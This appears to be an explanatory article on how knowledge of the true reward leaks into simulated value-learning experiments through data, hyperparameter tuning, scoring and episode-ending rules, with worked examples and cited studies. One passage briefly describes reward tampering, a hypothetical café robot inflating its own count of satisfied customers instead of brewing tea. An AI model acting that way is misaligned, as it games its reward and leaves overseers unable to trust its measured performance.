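# Ground-truth reward leakage in tests of simulated value learning

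## How a simulated value-learning experiment works and where the true reward enters

Value learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to work out what a person wants from evidence such as their actions or their choices between two results. Researchers need it because few human goals can be written as a formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, where it is unclear how to turn the robot's sensor readings into a score for how well the task is going. The online essay *What is ambitious value learning?* describes the most ambitious version, which is to learn a function that captures what humans care about, so that a machine pursuing it could serve people's interests better than they could themselves.

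A value-learning method is hard to test because checking whether it has inferred the right thing requires knowing what the person wanted, and a researcher who could write that down would hardly need the method. Most experiments avoid this problem by replacing the person with a program. The experimenter writes a reward function, a rule that gives each event in a task a number, and declares that these numbers are what the simulated person values. The program makes choices in line with the numbers, the method learns from those choices, and the experimenter checks the result against the reward function. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for this kind of work, explains that real people would be the ideal test, but nobody has access to a real person's reward function, and collecting human answers is slow.

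Research on learning from preferences relies mainly on simulated labellers, according to *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024). A review of the years 2012 to 2024, cited in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026), found that researchers had validated fewer than half of the proposed algorithms with human participants other than themselves.

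The experimenter knows the true reward throughout these experiments. If part of it reaches the method or influences the experimenter's decisions before the final evaluation, the score can overstate how well the method works. The method may then do worse with a real person, whose true reward the experimenter doesn't know.

### Agents, rewards and three families of method

An agent is a program that acts, and its environment is the world it acts in, usually a simulated one. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment and picks an action, and the environment passes into a new state. The rule by which the agent picks, which may involve chance, is its policy. A reward function R attaches a number to each step, and the sum of those numbers over one run is the return. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, wrote it as

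g = Σ γ^t · R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),

where s_t and a_t are the state and the action at step t. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, makes later rewards count for less; at γ = 1 the return is a plain sum. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the agent R and searches for the policy with the highest expected return. Value learning starts from the same task with R missing, and its methods fall into three families according to what they do about that.

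Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour. An agent can then train on the learned reward as it would on any other. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), posed the problem as extracting a reward function from behaviour that is already optimal. But behaviour never singles out one function, which is why the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the problem as ill-posed. For example, a function that gives zero for everything makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour, and doubling all the rewards leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

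Preference learning infers the reward from comparisons between pairs of behaviours. Christiano and colleagues showed people two video clips of an agent, each a second or two long, and asked which was better. They then fitted a neural network to predict reward, so that the clip the person picked would usually have the higher predicted total. A similar method learns from ratings on a scale.

Imitation learning trains an agent to reproduce what a demonstrator did. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the task by the learner's lack of a reward function. At best, such an agent matches its demonstrator. Experimenters still like to have a true reward for grading the agent, since it has no learned reward for them to inspect.

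### One experiment from start to finish

Experiments by Kharyal and colleagues show the whole cycle. Their method, R4, learns a reward function from ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". They tested it on three simulated machines, including a reaching arm and a running robot. Here, R* denotes the true reward, the function that represents the simulated person's values.

1. Write R*. Each task came with a reward function from its designers, and Kharyal and colleagues let that function play the part.
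2. Let a simulated person produce data from it. They trained an agent on R* and stored its runs together with their returns. A short program divided the range of returns into bins and gave each run the rating of its bin.
3. Hide R*. The method received the runs and the ratings, without the returns.
4. Train the method. R4 adjusted its learned reward until the order of the predicted returns matched the order of the ratings. A fresh agent then trained on the learned reward alone.
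5. Score the result with R*. The experimenters measured the fresh agent's return under the true reward and set it beside the returns of two other agents, one using a rival rating method and one using R* itself.

R4 beat the rival on all three tasks, in speed of learning or in final return.

Lee and colleagues score the agent that learned from preferences by dividing its average return by that of an agent trained directly on R*, so 1.0 means that hiding R* did not reduce the return. An agent can score above 1.0. On eight simulated robotics tasks, Christiano and colleagues found that 700 simulated comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward and that 1,400 did slightly better, perhaps because the learned reward also gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to reward. Gleave and colleagues proposed measuring the distance between the learned reward and R* directly, without training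 a new agent, because a poor return may mean only that the agent's training failed.

Experiments with language models use much the same design. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, examines how few human choices it takes to improve a model's answers. Its simulated person is a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. The reward model scores each of two answers, converts the scores into a probability of preferring one, and draws a choice at random with that probability. With fewer than 20,000 of these choices, the learner, a Gemma model with nine billion parameters, matched what a standard method achieved with 200,000, as judged by the same reward model. This reward model is the experiment's R*, and the experimenters can consult it whenever they like, just as they could a handwritten formula.

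### Tea and coffee

A case small enough to do on paper makes the machinery plain. A simulated person values a cup of tea at 1 and a cup of coffee at 0. That is R*. People are not perfectly consistent, so the program does not order tea every time. It orders tea with probability

P(tea) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b·d)),

where d is the difference in value between the two drinks, here 1, and b sets how reliably the person goes for the better one. At b = 0 the choice is a coin toss; as b grows very large the person always orders tea. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, a standard one in the field. Asghari and colleagues generate choices with it, and Christiano and colleagues fit their learned reward with it. For b = 1 the probability is 1/(1 + e^(−1)) = 0.731, or about 73%.

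The experimenter runs the program 1,000 times, gets (say) 731 teas and 269 coffees, and passes only these counts to the method. The method assumes the same formula with the same b, and solves for d:

d = ln(731/269) / b = 1.0.

The learned reward puts tea one unit above coffee, as R* does. The values could be 1 and 0 or 6 and 5, but this doesn't affect any choice between the drinks. An agent that trains on the learned reward serves tea every time. Over ten cups it earns a return of 10 under R*, the maximum possible, so its normalised score is 1.0. The estimated difference between the drinks varies by chance, with a typical error of about 0.2 for 100 choices and about 0.07 for 1,000, and the error shrinks further with more data.

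The tea experiment used the same formula to produce the choices and to interpret them. A simulated person who follows the formula that the method assumes is a matched simulator. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) openly uses one to find out how well a model of preference would perform if people followed it perfectly, which is a reasonable question. But in the tea experiment, the match also helped the method get the right answer. The counts fix only the product of b and d, so a person with b = 2 and d = 0.5 would also order tea 73% of the time. The method arrived at d = 1.0 because the experimenter had set b to 1 in both the simulator and the method. Nobody can look up b for a real tea drinker, whose choices may not follow the formula at all.

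### Where the true reward acts

The true reward R* can affect an experiment in four ways: through the data, the environment, the researcher's choice of settings, and the scoring.

Experimenters use a simulated person to produce the data, and they can make that person fallible on purpose. Lee and colleagues built one who gives the wrong answer a tenth of the time and another who attends mostly to the end of a clip. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) uses similar variants, but the answers are still based on R*. Experimenters may also use the true reward for more than generating answers. Kharyal and colleagues trained their data-producing agent on R*, so their collection could include skilled runs before anyone had expressed a preference. Because they knew the returns, they could also draw an equal number of runs from each rating class. When eight human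 participants did the rating, the classes were uneven, and some participants put only one run into certain classes.

*Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2026) is a subtler case. Dong and colleagues state that a hidden reward may generate the comparisons and be used for evaluation, but that their learning algorithm never has access to it. However, one of their methods trains on labels that name the right action in sample situations, and in a simulation the right action follows from the reward. They acknowledge this, treat the method as a diagnostic baseline, and go on to methods that need no such labels.

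The environment can reveal the goal even when no reward is visible. If a run ends as soon as a robot falls over, the agent can learn something about falling from the ending. Christiano and colleagues removed such endings from their tasks for this reason.

Settings are the choices a researcher makes before or during training, such as learning rate, network size or stopping time. *A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* (2024) describes a search that kept the settings that earned the highest average reward from the environment, although imitation learning by definition works without a reward.

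Scoring is where everyone expects to find R*, and it does no harm there so long as nothing flows back.

### What counts as reward leakage

Reward leakage occurs when information about the true reward reaches the method or influences the researcher's choices before the final score, even though that information would be missing in real use.

Information about R* is leakage only if it would be missing in real use. The 731 cups of tea carry information about R*, but they are not leakage, because a real tea drinker would supply choices too. A line of code that reads "tea = 1" would be leakage. Some cases depend on the use the researcher has in mind, so that use has to be specified before anyone can decide whether there is leakage. For example, labels that name the right action are leakage if the finished system will learn only from people's comparisons, but they are legitimate data if an expert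 will be there to demonstrate.

The true reward can leak through the researcher even when the code has no flaw. Suppose someone trains the tea method under ten settings, looks up each agent's return under R*, and keeps the agent with the highest return. The researcher has then used R* to select the agent, even though the method never read it.

Using R* for one final score is legitimate if the researcher fixes every choice first, computes the return once, and reports it whatever it is. If the researcher sees a poor score, changes a setting and runs the experiment again, R* has influenced the choice of settings, which is leakage.

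Test-set contamination, the more familiar fault, occurs when examples reserved for the final test appear earlier, in training or selection. An experiment can avoid it and still leak the true reward. Asghari and colleagues kept their prompts separate, with 200,000 for training, 1,000 for choosing settings and another 1,000 for the final evaluation, but the Gemini-based model judged both of the smaller sets. For their baseline, the standard method, they saved a copy of the model every 160 batches and kept the one this judge rated highest. At 64 choices per batch, a run of 200,000 choices yields about twenty copies, and judging each on 1,000 prompts takes about 20,000 verdicts. A company using human raters would have to pay for those verdicts, but in the simulation they took no human time. This selection helped the baseline, which the new method still beat, so it does not inflate the headline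 result.

Leakage is also distinct from reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the mechanism that delivers its reward. A café robot would be tampering if it learned to increase its own count of satisfied customers and stopped brewing tea. Leakage of R* is a fault in how people set up and ran the experiment, and it can happen even if the agent does nothing wrong.

### The ground-truth gap

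Anyone reading a score from such an experiment has to ask whether R* leaked and, if it did not, what the score shows about people, who may not have an R* and whose R* nobody could read if they did.

Careful procedure can answer the question about leakage, but even a flawless experiment leaves the question about people open. This is because of what may be called the ground-truth gap, the difference between an experiment in which the researcher can read the true reward and a real case in which nobody can. When Christiano and colleagues knew the reward function, they measured the return. When they had none, they described a goal in words, had a human judge the behaviour and published videos. They noted that this is the situation in which their method would be useful in practice. One video shows a simulated one-legged robot doing backflips, which it learned from 900 comparisons in under an hour.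 Viewers can recognise the backflips, but there is no return to report. Gleave and colleagues also observed that comparison with a true reward is rarely possible outside benchmarks.

The benchmark designers did not write their reward functions to describe anyone's values. Christiano and colleagues removed a penalty for large torques, the twisting forces at a robot's joints, from the robotics tasks they used, because a person watching a clip cannot see torque and so could hardly have a preference about it.

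A test can still depend on the true reward when real people supply the labels. Metcalf and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged walker to stand, walk and run, once on simulated labels and once on the majority verdicts of a crowd, with 50 people judging each pair of clips. The two sets of agents scored almost the same until the last round of feedback, after which the crowd-trained agents scored lower. On the standing task, they averaged 0.61 of the return of an agent trained on the task's own reward, against 0.96 for the agents trained on simulated labels. On the running task, the figures were 0.53 and 0.60. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people guide an agent less well once its behaviour is close to the target. That may be right, and it fits with their observation that an agent the crowd had taught to walk was running. But all these scores are calculated with the reward function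 that also produced the simulated labels, so an agent scores lower for any departure from that function, whether the crowd judged carelessly or wanted a different way of standing.

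## Tuning a method with the true reward

A researcher who picks a method's settings by their return under the true reward, R*, leaks R* into the test even if training never uses it. This happens with the tea method when it is trained under ten settings and the best is picked this way. How much the leak inflates the score depends on how many settings the researcher tries and how well a user could choose among them without R*.

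Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, call choosing hyperparameters by the true reward a major flaw in how researchers evaluate imitation learning, since anyone who had the reward function could train an agent on it directly. The organisers of BASALT, a competition whose tasks have no reward function, have given a similar warning. Hussenot and colleagues propose that researchers choose settings using only information that will be available when the method is used. By that rule, tuning on success is fair if the eventual user can have someone watch each trained robot and judge whether it succeeded.

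### What the best of 25 is worth

Suppose a researcher tries many settings. Their true scores are returns under R*, rescaled so that a random agent gets 0 and the demonstrator gets 1, and they follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. A setting picked blindly scores m on average. The highest of 25 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.965 standard deviations above the mean, so a researcher who trains 25 agents and keeps the best by R* can expect

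m + 1.965 · s.

A user without R* has to choose with a proxy metric, such as how closely each agent's actions match the demonstrator's. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true score across the settings. If the two are jointly normal, a setting whose proxy value lies z standard deviations above average has a true score that lies, on average, r · z standard deviations above average. For the best of 25 by the proxy, z averages 1.965, so the user can expect

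m + 1.965 · r · s.

With m = 0.5 and s = 0.15, the researcher gets 0.79. The user gets 0.65 if r = 0.5, and 0.50, no better than a blind pick, if r = 0. If a paper reports only the 0.79, readers can't tell which of these to expect. Trying more settings widens the gap. The best of 100 lies about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the researcher gets 0.88, while the user with a useless proxy (r = 0) still gets 0.50.

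Real scores can be far more skewed than a normal distribution. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) reports final scores for randomly drawn settings. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, 90% of settings scored 0.18 or less, the top 5% scored at least 0.56, and the best scored 1.10. The chance that 25 random settings include at least one from the top 5% is 1 − 0.95^25, or 72%. A researcher who tries 25 settings and uses R* to pick the best will therefore usually get 0.56 or better, while one who picks at random will do so only 5% of the time.

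Measurement error adds to the problem. Suppose all 25 settings have a true score of 0.5, but each measured average is off by about 0.05 because it comes from a limited number of runs. The best measured average will then be about 0.60. Rerunning that setting on fresh episodes brings its score back to 0.5. Fresh episodes don't correct for leakage, though. If the 25 agents really differ and R* is used to pick the best one, that agent will still score 0.79, but nobody could have identified it without R*.

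Choosing when to stop training has the same effect, because every saved copy of the agent is another candidate. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) measured the size of this effect. In its experiments, a strong language model learns from the faulty labels of a weaker one, and the score is the share it closes of the performance gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels. On language tasks, using the correct labels to choose the best stopping point closed 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end, and 10 points more than using the weak labels to choose it. The paper says that using the correct labels this way "cheats" and is not a valid method.

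The benefit also differed between methods. Where the two models were furthest apart, using the correct labels to decide when to stop training added 15 points to plain training but only about 5 to a variant with an extra confidence term in its training objective. So giving two methods the same access to R* does not make the comparison fair, since one may gain much more from it.

R* can also affect which evaluation a paper reports. *A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation*, which also chose its settings by reward, tested six algorithms on fitting a part with four holes over four pegs, with about a millimetre to spare. It evaluated each policy ten times during training and reported the evaluation with the highest average return. The reason given was that algorithms peak at different times, so a fixed stopping point would favour some over others. With 200 demonstrations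 in the least noisy version of the task, five of the six algorithms scored between 0.42 and 0.45, above the 0.40 scored by the expert they were copying.

They also shifted the chosen settings by 15% in either direction. Five algorithms still scored between 0.25 and 0.35, close to the expert's 0.29 on that test. The sixth, GAIL, fell to −1.35, although it had been among the best with its tuned settings. That lower score matters to a user who would have to guess GAIL's settings.

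### A hundred simulated practitioners

Hussenot and colleagues measured what happens when the person tuning an algorithm cannot see the true reward. They used three imitation algorithms. Behavioural cloning learns to predict the expert's action from the state the expert was in. Adversarial imitation learning trains a classifier to tell the agent and expert apart by their behaviour, and rewards the agent when the classifier mistakes the agent's behaviour for the expert's. Primal Wasserstein imitation learning, or PWIL, rewards the agent for keeping its states and actions close to the expert's, as measured by a distance between the two collections.

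The agents learned nine simulated tasks. Five came from the standard OpenAI Gym collection and involved moving the simulated robots Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid. The other four came from Adroit, in which a robot hand turns a pen, moves an object, opens a door or hammers a nail. The agents had 11 demonstrations for each Gym task and 20 for each Adroit task, with five more held back for validation.

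For each pairing of algorithm and task, Hussenot and colleagues drew 100 random combinations of settings and trained each with five random seeds, which produced 500 agents per pairing and 13,500 in all. They then simulated 100 practitioners, 20 for each seed. Each practitioner drew 25 of the 100 combinations, chose the best by some metric, and was scored by the true return of the chosen agent. The benchmark was a practitioner who chose by the true return. The others used one of the following proxies.

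| Proxy metric | What it measures | How well it chose |
|---|---|---|
| Action error | Difference between the agent's and the expert's actions in states the expert visited | Worse than state divergence, though it reached at least 75% of the expert's score in some cases |
| State divergence | Wasserstein distance between the states the agent visits and those the expert visited, roughly the least movement that turns one set into the other | Best for all three algorithms |
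| Random network distillation | How unfamiliar the agent's behaviour looks to a network trained on the expert's data | Good on Gym, weaker on Adroit |
| Imitation return | Return under the method's own learned reward (not available for behavioural cloning) | Usually worse than action error |

Hussenot and colleagues computed action error and state divergence on both the training demonstrations and the held-out ones, and found little difference. Imitation return's poor performance matters especially for value learning, because a learned reward is the most obvious substitute for the true one. In adversarial imitation, the learned reward keeps changing during training, so a high value in one run may mean less than a lower value in another.

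When practitioners chose settings by the true return, their agents matched or beat the expert on almost every task. On the hammer task, all three algorithms scored between 1.24 and 1.28 times as high as the expert. Hussenot and colleagues argue that the algorithms should not beat an expert they only try to copy, and they attribute the result to the selection process. Some agents depart from the expert in ways that happen to earn more reward, and selecting by reward favors those agents.

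On Adroit, all three algorithms did much worse when practitioners tuned them with proxies instead of the return. Hussenot and colleagues conclude that tuning on return can lead researchers to significantly overestimate how well an algorithm will do when no reward is available.

But the paper also reports that when practitioners used state divergence to choose the algorithm as well as its settings, they got returns close to the demonstrator's on both suites. This is compatible with the gap on Adroit, which concerns one algorithm at a time. A practitioner who can switch between three algorithms can avoid the one that fails on a given task, and so may end up with a good agent even though the published score for each algorithm was too high.

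Action error was a poor guide for choosing between algorithms. It tended to favour behavioural cloning, which is trained to minimise that error, even on tasks where another algorithm earned more reward.

### When matching the demonstrator is enough

State divergence is a fair way to choose settings because a real user can compare an agent's behaviour with the demonstrations they have. It may not work as well outside these nine tasks.

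The metric requires running each agent repeatedly. Hussenot and colleagues used ten episodes for each measurement and measured each agent 20 times during training, so comparing 25 configurations and their stopping times this way would take 5,000 episodes. That takes little effort in simulation but a great deal of work on a physical robot. The metric also requires a sensible distance between states, which is easy to define for joint angles and harder for camera images.

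The demonstrations also have to be good. On the Gym tasks, the demonstrator was an agent trained on the environment's reward, so imitating it closely was nearly the same as earning a high reward. If the demonstrator is clumsy, an agent that is clumsy in the same way will do well on the metric. Hussenot and colleagues list imperfect demonstrations, partial observation and visual inputs as problems for future work.

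Even when the demonstrator is an expert, closeness to the demonstrator may not help to choose between competent agents. In the peg-fitting comparison, the three algorithms with the highest rewards had the largest Wasserstein distances from the expert. This is limited evidence against state divergence, because the distance covered states and actions together and the comparison included only the best policies, whose scores were within a few hundredths of one another. State divergence could still be good at ruling out failures, which is most of what a practitioner with 25 random configurations needs.

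Robot builders often can't run every candidate, so they fall back on action error, which they can compute from recorded demonstrations. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) tested four imitation policies on a low-cost arm, training them on 12 to 200 episodes. As the data grew, error on held-out episodes fell and success rose. One policy went from 1 success in 40 attempts with 12 episodes to 37 in 40 with 100. But the error tracked the number of training episodes so closely (a correlation of −0.95 to −0.99 with its logarithm) that it gave no more information than the episode count did. Among checkpoints trained on the same episodes, the correlation between error and success was about zero. This is the relevant r in the formula above, because a practitioner usually has a fixed set of demonstrations.

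In *RACE*, Kim, Nah and Lee (2026) propose a better score that also needs only recorded successful runs. At each moment, it ignores differences between the predicted and recorded actions that are no larger than those typically found between successful runs in similar states. It then multiplies the scores for each moment along the run, so one large mistake reduces the weight of everything after it. Kim, Nah and Lee reason that a robot that has dropped a cup, for example, will never reach the later states in the recording, so its predictions there matter little.

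Kim and colleagues tested the RACE score on eight simulated two-armed tasks. They saved 12 checkpoints per training run and ran 200 trials of each to measure its real success rate. The rank correlation with success averaged 0.83 for RACE, 0.52 for the loss on held-out demonstrations and −0.22 for plain action error. Choosing a checkpoint by action error lost, on average, half the difference in success rate between the best and worst checkpoints, compared with 8% when choosing by RACE.

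The correlation for held-out loss was 0.97 on a drawer-tidying task, where it beat RACE, but −0.89 on a can-sorting task. Finding out which to expect on a new task requires the trials that the proxy was supposed to make unnecessary. RACE's correlation averaged 0.80 when its settings were tuned to each task and 0.69 with one shared set. The lower figure is the safer one for a new task, because finding the settings that rank checkpoints best requires the checkpoints' success rates. Kim and colleagues recommend using the score to shortlist checkpoints and then testing those on the robot.

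Tuning with a proxy can also work nearly as well as tuning with the true reward. *DataMIL* (2025) selects which demonstrations to train on, a choice that can leak R* just as the choice of a learning rate can. On four simulated manipulation tasks, choosing the data by a proxy lowered success only slightly compared with choosing it by actual trials. Reporting both figures, as the paper does, shows readers how much the results depend on having the true reward.

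### Borrowing settings from another task

A user might also tune on a similar task whose reward is known and reuse the settings on the target task. This is not leakage if such a task will be available in real use. How well it works depends on whether settings that suit one task also suit the other. Hussenot and colleagues tested this by taking the best settings from each of their nine tasks and trying them on the other eight.

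Adversarial imitation scored 1.10 on Humanoid with settings chosen there, but only 0.06, about the score of a random agent, with settings chosen on Hopper. On the door-opening task, behavioural cloning matched or beat the expert with settings from any of the nine tasks. Using settings from another task lowered scores most on the hardest tasks. Tuning on several tasks at once helped, but even settings tuned on all the other tasks in a suite did worse than settings chosen by state divergence on the task itself.

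Researchers can also tune a method in a simulation of the task built from records. Coblin, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL*, using sensor logs from a water treatment plant in Drayton Valley, Alberta. Their agent predicted readings such as membrane pressure and took no actions. They tested learning rates in models built from the logs, then checked the ranking against later real data. Models that looked up similar moments in the logs generally ranked the learning rates correctly, but neural network models did poorly.

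Coblin and colleagues could check their choice because the plant's sensors later recorded the values the agent was trying to predict. A researcher who tunes a method on simulated people and then uses it with real ones has no such record for checking whether the settings still work.

### What two recent papers tuned, and on what

Tuning on R* is still common enough that recent papers describe it in their methods sections. Tanaka, Kutsuzawa and colleagues (2026), in *SynIL*, present a way to learn from demonstrations of mixed quality without any labels. Their idea comes from neuroscience: skilled movements tend to combine a few coordinated patterns, which the field calls synergies. They score each stretch of movement as

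ξ = log ζ + η · log σ,

where ζ measures how well a few patterns account for the movement and σ measures how much the robot's states and actions vary. Without the second term, a robot standing still would score very well. A network learns a reward from these scores, and an agent trains on that reward.

η sets the amount of credit given for variation. Tanaka and colleagues adjusted it by hand until the learned reward had the highest correlation with the true reward, and settled on 0.05. They also tuned the other training settings by hand to maximise each algorithm's performance, including that of the behavioural cloning baseline. They then present the correlation with the true reward as a result. It was above 0.8 on seven of nine locomotion datasets and between 0.5 and 0.6 on the other two.

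They acknowledge in their limitations that the procedure still uses the true reward implicitly. They argue that the result nevertheless shows that coordination contains enough information to judge demonstrations, given the right η, and that one value worked across different tasks and robot bodies. That is a reasonable defence of the idea. A single number shared by nine datasets can't hold much information about R*, so the correlations are probably not greatly inflated.

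They also kept η at 0.05 for demonstrations by human operators, where SynIL succeeded in 94% of attempts at moving a can, compared with 57% for behavioural cloning. This is better evidence for that value of η than the correlations are, although the other settings were still tuned for performance. The experiments don't show how someone without the true reward would have arrived at 0.05.

*Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) studies a robot arm that learns how circumstances change what matters to a person. For example, distance from the stove matters more when the stove is hot. The method first learns these context-dependent features from comparisons, then learns a reward that combines them. With simulated users, it was up to 15% more accurate than the best competing method when it had only five to ten comparisons for the second stage. Accuracy is the share of pairs of situations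 that the learned reward ranks in the same order as R*.

The researchers chose the settings for their features by measuring squared error against the true feature functions. For the rival methods' shared representations, they chose settings by accuracy on the training rewards. For the second stage of both their own method and the rivals, they chose the design and settings by accuracy across ten test rewards. Elsewhere the paper describes a set of ten test rewards as "used solely for evaluation". Unless these are two different sets, the final score comes from the same rewards used to choose the settings.

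Two features of the study limit how much this tuning weakens its results. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues tuned only in one of three simulated environments, where the robot carries a block, and their method also performed best in the other two, where the robot carries a cup or a utensil. They also tuned the competing methods in the same way and gave them more flexible reward networks.

They could easily have avoided the overlap. Each environment had 125 possible rewards. The largest rival trained on 50 of them, and the test used another 10. Tuning on ten of the remaining 65 would have kept the test rewards from influencing the choice of settings. This would still have required known rewards, but only for simulated people outside the test. A robot manufacturer could do the same before customers use its product.

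## Environments that give the goal away

A researcher can fix every setting in advance, keep R* out of the training code, and still pass part of the goal to the method through the environment. Most test environments began as tasks for ordinary reinforcement learning, and their designers built them around R*.

The rule that ends a run often reveals information about the goal. Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, earns reward for moving forward, and its run stops if it falls. Suppose an agent instead receives a constant reward c at every step. Ignoring discounting, it collects c · T over a run of T steps. If c is positive, the agent does best by prolonging the run, so it learns to stay upright. If c is negative, it does best by falling over at once. A constant contains no information about hopping, so anything the agent learns about staying upright comes from the rule that ends the run.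 If every run had the same length, all policies would earn the same total, and the agent would have nothing to learn from.

A time limit that stops every run at the same step gives no hint of the goal. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, a guide to a widely used collection of environments, distinguishes truncation, where an outside condition such as a time limit ends the run, from termination, where the run ends in success, failure or a fall.

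An environment may also leave only one thing worth doing. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that they wanted an open world with many possible goals because in many Atari games an agent that fails to make progress gets stuck or dies. Observations can also leak reward information. Atari games display the score on the screen, where an agent could read it. Amanda Dsouza (2022), in *Reward Leakage in Imitation Learning*, notes that some robotics environments send a flag named "is_success" with each observation.

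### A third of the expert's return without an expert

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, showed how much an ending can be worth. They were studying GAIL, the best-known form of adversarial imitation learning. Its classifier, called the discriminator, looks at each step and outputs a number D between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the step came from the expert. A common formula then pays the agent

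r = −ln(1 − D),

which is never negative.

Kostrikov and colleagues left the discriminator untrained and fixed its output at 0.5, so the agent earned −ln(0.5) = ln 2, or about 0.69, per step regardless of what it did. They gave it no demonstrations, so no part of the system learned anything about the expert. Ordinary reinforcement learning on this constant reward still taught the agent to control the Hopper robot, with a return of around 1000 under R*, about a third of the expert's.

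Without any demonstrations, the constant reward even beat behavioural cloning, which learns from them. But the experimenters had made imitation harder by keeping only every twentieth step of each demonstration. The comparison with the expert is more informative, because it shows that if an imitation method using this formula scores a third of the expert's return on Hopper, its demonstrations may have contributed nothing.

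Another common formula, r = ln D, is never positive. It suits tasks where the agent should finish quickly, but on Hopper the agent learns to fall. To choose between the two formulas, a researcher needs to know whether long runs are good or bad, which is a fact about R*. The open-source library imitation implements these algorithms, and its developers warn that a method can solve two popular test tasks by learning a single bit, the sign of the reward. In CartPole the run ends when a balanced pole falls, and in MountainCar it ends when a car reaches the top of a hill.

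A third formula, ln D − ln(1 − D), can take either sign, but it doesn't remove the problem. Early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes an unskilled agent from the expert, so most rewards are negative and the agent learns to end its runs early.

### Why a detour pays

Kostrikov and colleagues use a task with three states to show how an always-positive reward can also work against the goal. The expert starts in state 1, then goes to state 2 and then to the goal, where the run ends. A second agent goes from state 1 to state 2, back to state 1, to state 2 again, and then to the goal.

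For each kind of step, a fully trained discriminator sets D to the expert's share divided by the sum of the expert's and the agent's shares. Half of the expert's steps go from 1 to 2 and half from 2 to the goal. Half of the looping agent's steps go from 1 to 2, a quarter from 2 to the goal, and a quarter backwards.

| Step | D | Reward, −ln(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 to state 2 | 1/2 | 0.693 |
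| State 2 to the goal | 2/3 | 1.099 |
| State 2 back to state 1 | 0 | 0 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, the two routes earn

expert: 0.693 + 0.99 · 1.099 = 1.78

loop: 0.693 + 0.99 · 0 + 0.99² · 0.693 + 0.99³ · 1.099 = 2.44.

The agent earns more by delaying, even though the discriminator correctly identifies the backward step as something the expert never does. The paper gives the rewards as 0.3 and 0.477, which are base-10 logarithms. Changing the base multiplies every reward by the same factor, so looping still earns more. With these rewards, the expert's route would earn more only at a discount factor below about 0.73, far lower than researchers normally use.

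Training the discriminator further doesn't help. If the agent copied the expert perfectly, D would be 1/2 on both of the expert's steps. The direct route would then earn 1.38, and a detour would earn 2.05, assuming the backward step still earned nothing. So the agent has a reason to abandon the expert's behaviour even after learning it.

The same formula thus raises scores on Hopper and lowers them on tasks where the agent must reach a goal. A researcher who tested only on Hopper could credit the imitation method for scores that came from a lucky match between the formula and the environment.

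### Rewards for what follows the end

Both formulas go wrong because the software treats the time after a run as worth zero. Zero is the worst possible outcome when all other rewards are positive, and the best when they are all negative. Kostrikov and colleagues instead imagine that the agent enters an absorbing state, one it can never leave, and they let the discriminator learn a reward for being there. The value of the last step, T, becomes

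r(s_T, a_T) + Σ γ^(t−T) · r(absorbing state), summed over all t after T.

In practice, each observation gets one extra number, which is 1 in the absorbing state and 0 elsewhere. The discriminator can then detect whether the expert's runs end in the absorbing state.

In the three-state task, the direct route reaches the absorbing state two steps sooner than the loop. If the absorbing state gives a reward of x per step and the other rewards stay the same, those two steps add 0.99² · x + 0.99³ · x, or about 1.95x, to the direct route's return. The loop's advantage was 0.66, so the direct route is better for any x above 0.34. A discriminator that outputs 0.5 in the absorbing state gives x = 0.69.

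Kostrikov and colleagues tested the fix on a simulated Kuka robot arm with three blocks on a table. One task was to reach a given block in as few frames as possible, and the other was to push one block next to another. People wearing virtual-reality headsets supplied 600 demonstrations, which were noisy and not always efficient. The agent failed completely with the always-positive reward and no absorbing state, but it quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations with the learned reward for the absorbing state.

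The fix works less well when a run can end in several ways. In the gridworld GoToDoor, the agent should open the red door, but opening any of four doors ends the run. In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) found that their version of the method succeeded there only 26% of the time. They suggest that the reward for finishing is so large that the difference between finishing correctly and wrongly has little effect.

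More importantly for value learning, the fix removes a bias but not the leak. The *imitation* library's developers observe that it only lets all algorithms exploit the ending equally. In *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2023) gave absorbing-state indicators to the methods they compared. This makes the ranking fairer, but the endings may still raise every score.

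### Taking the endings out

In the robotics tasks used by Christiano and colleagues, a run had originally stopped when certain measurements left a set range, for instance because the robot had fallen. They let the run continue and added a penalty for leaving the range to the reward function. In the Atari games, they still reset the game when the player lost, but did not signal to the agent that a life or a game was over. They also blacked out the score, the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro.

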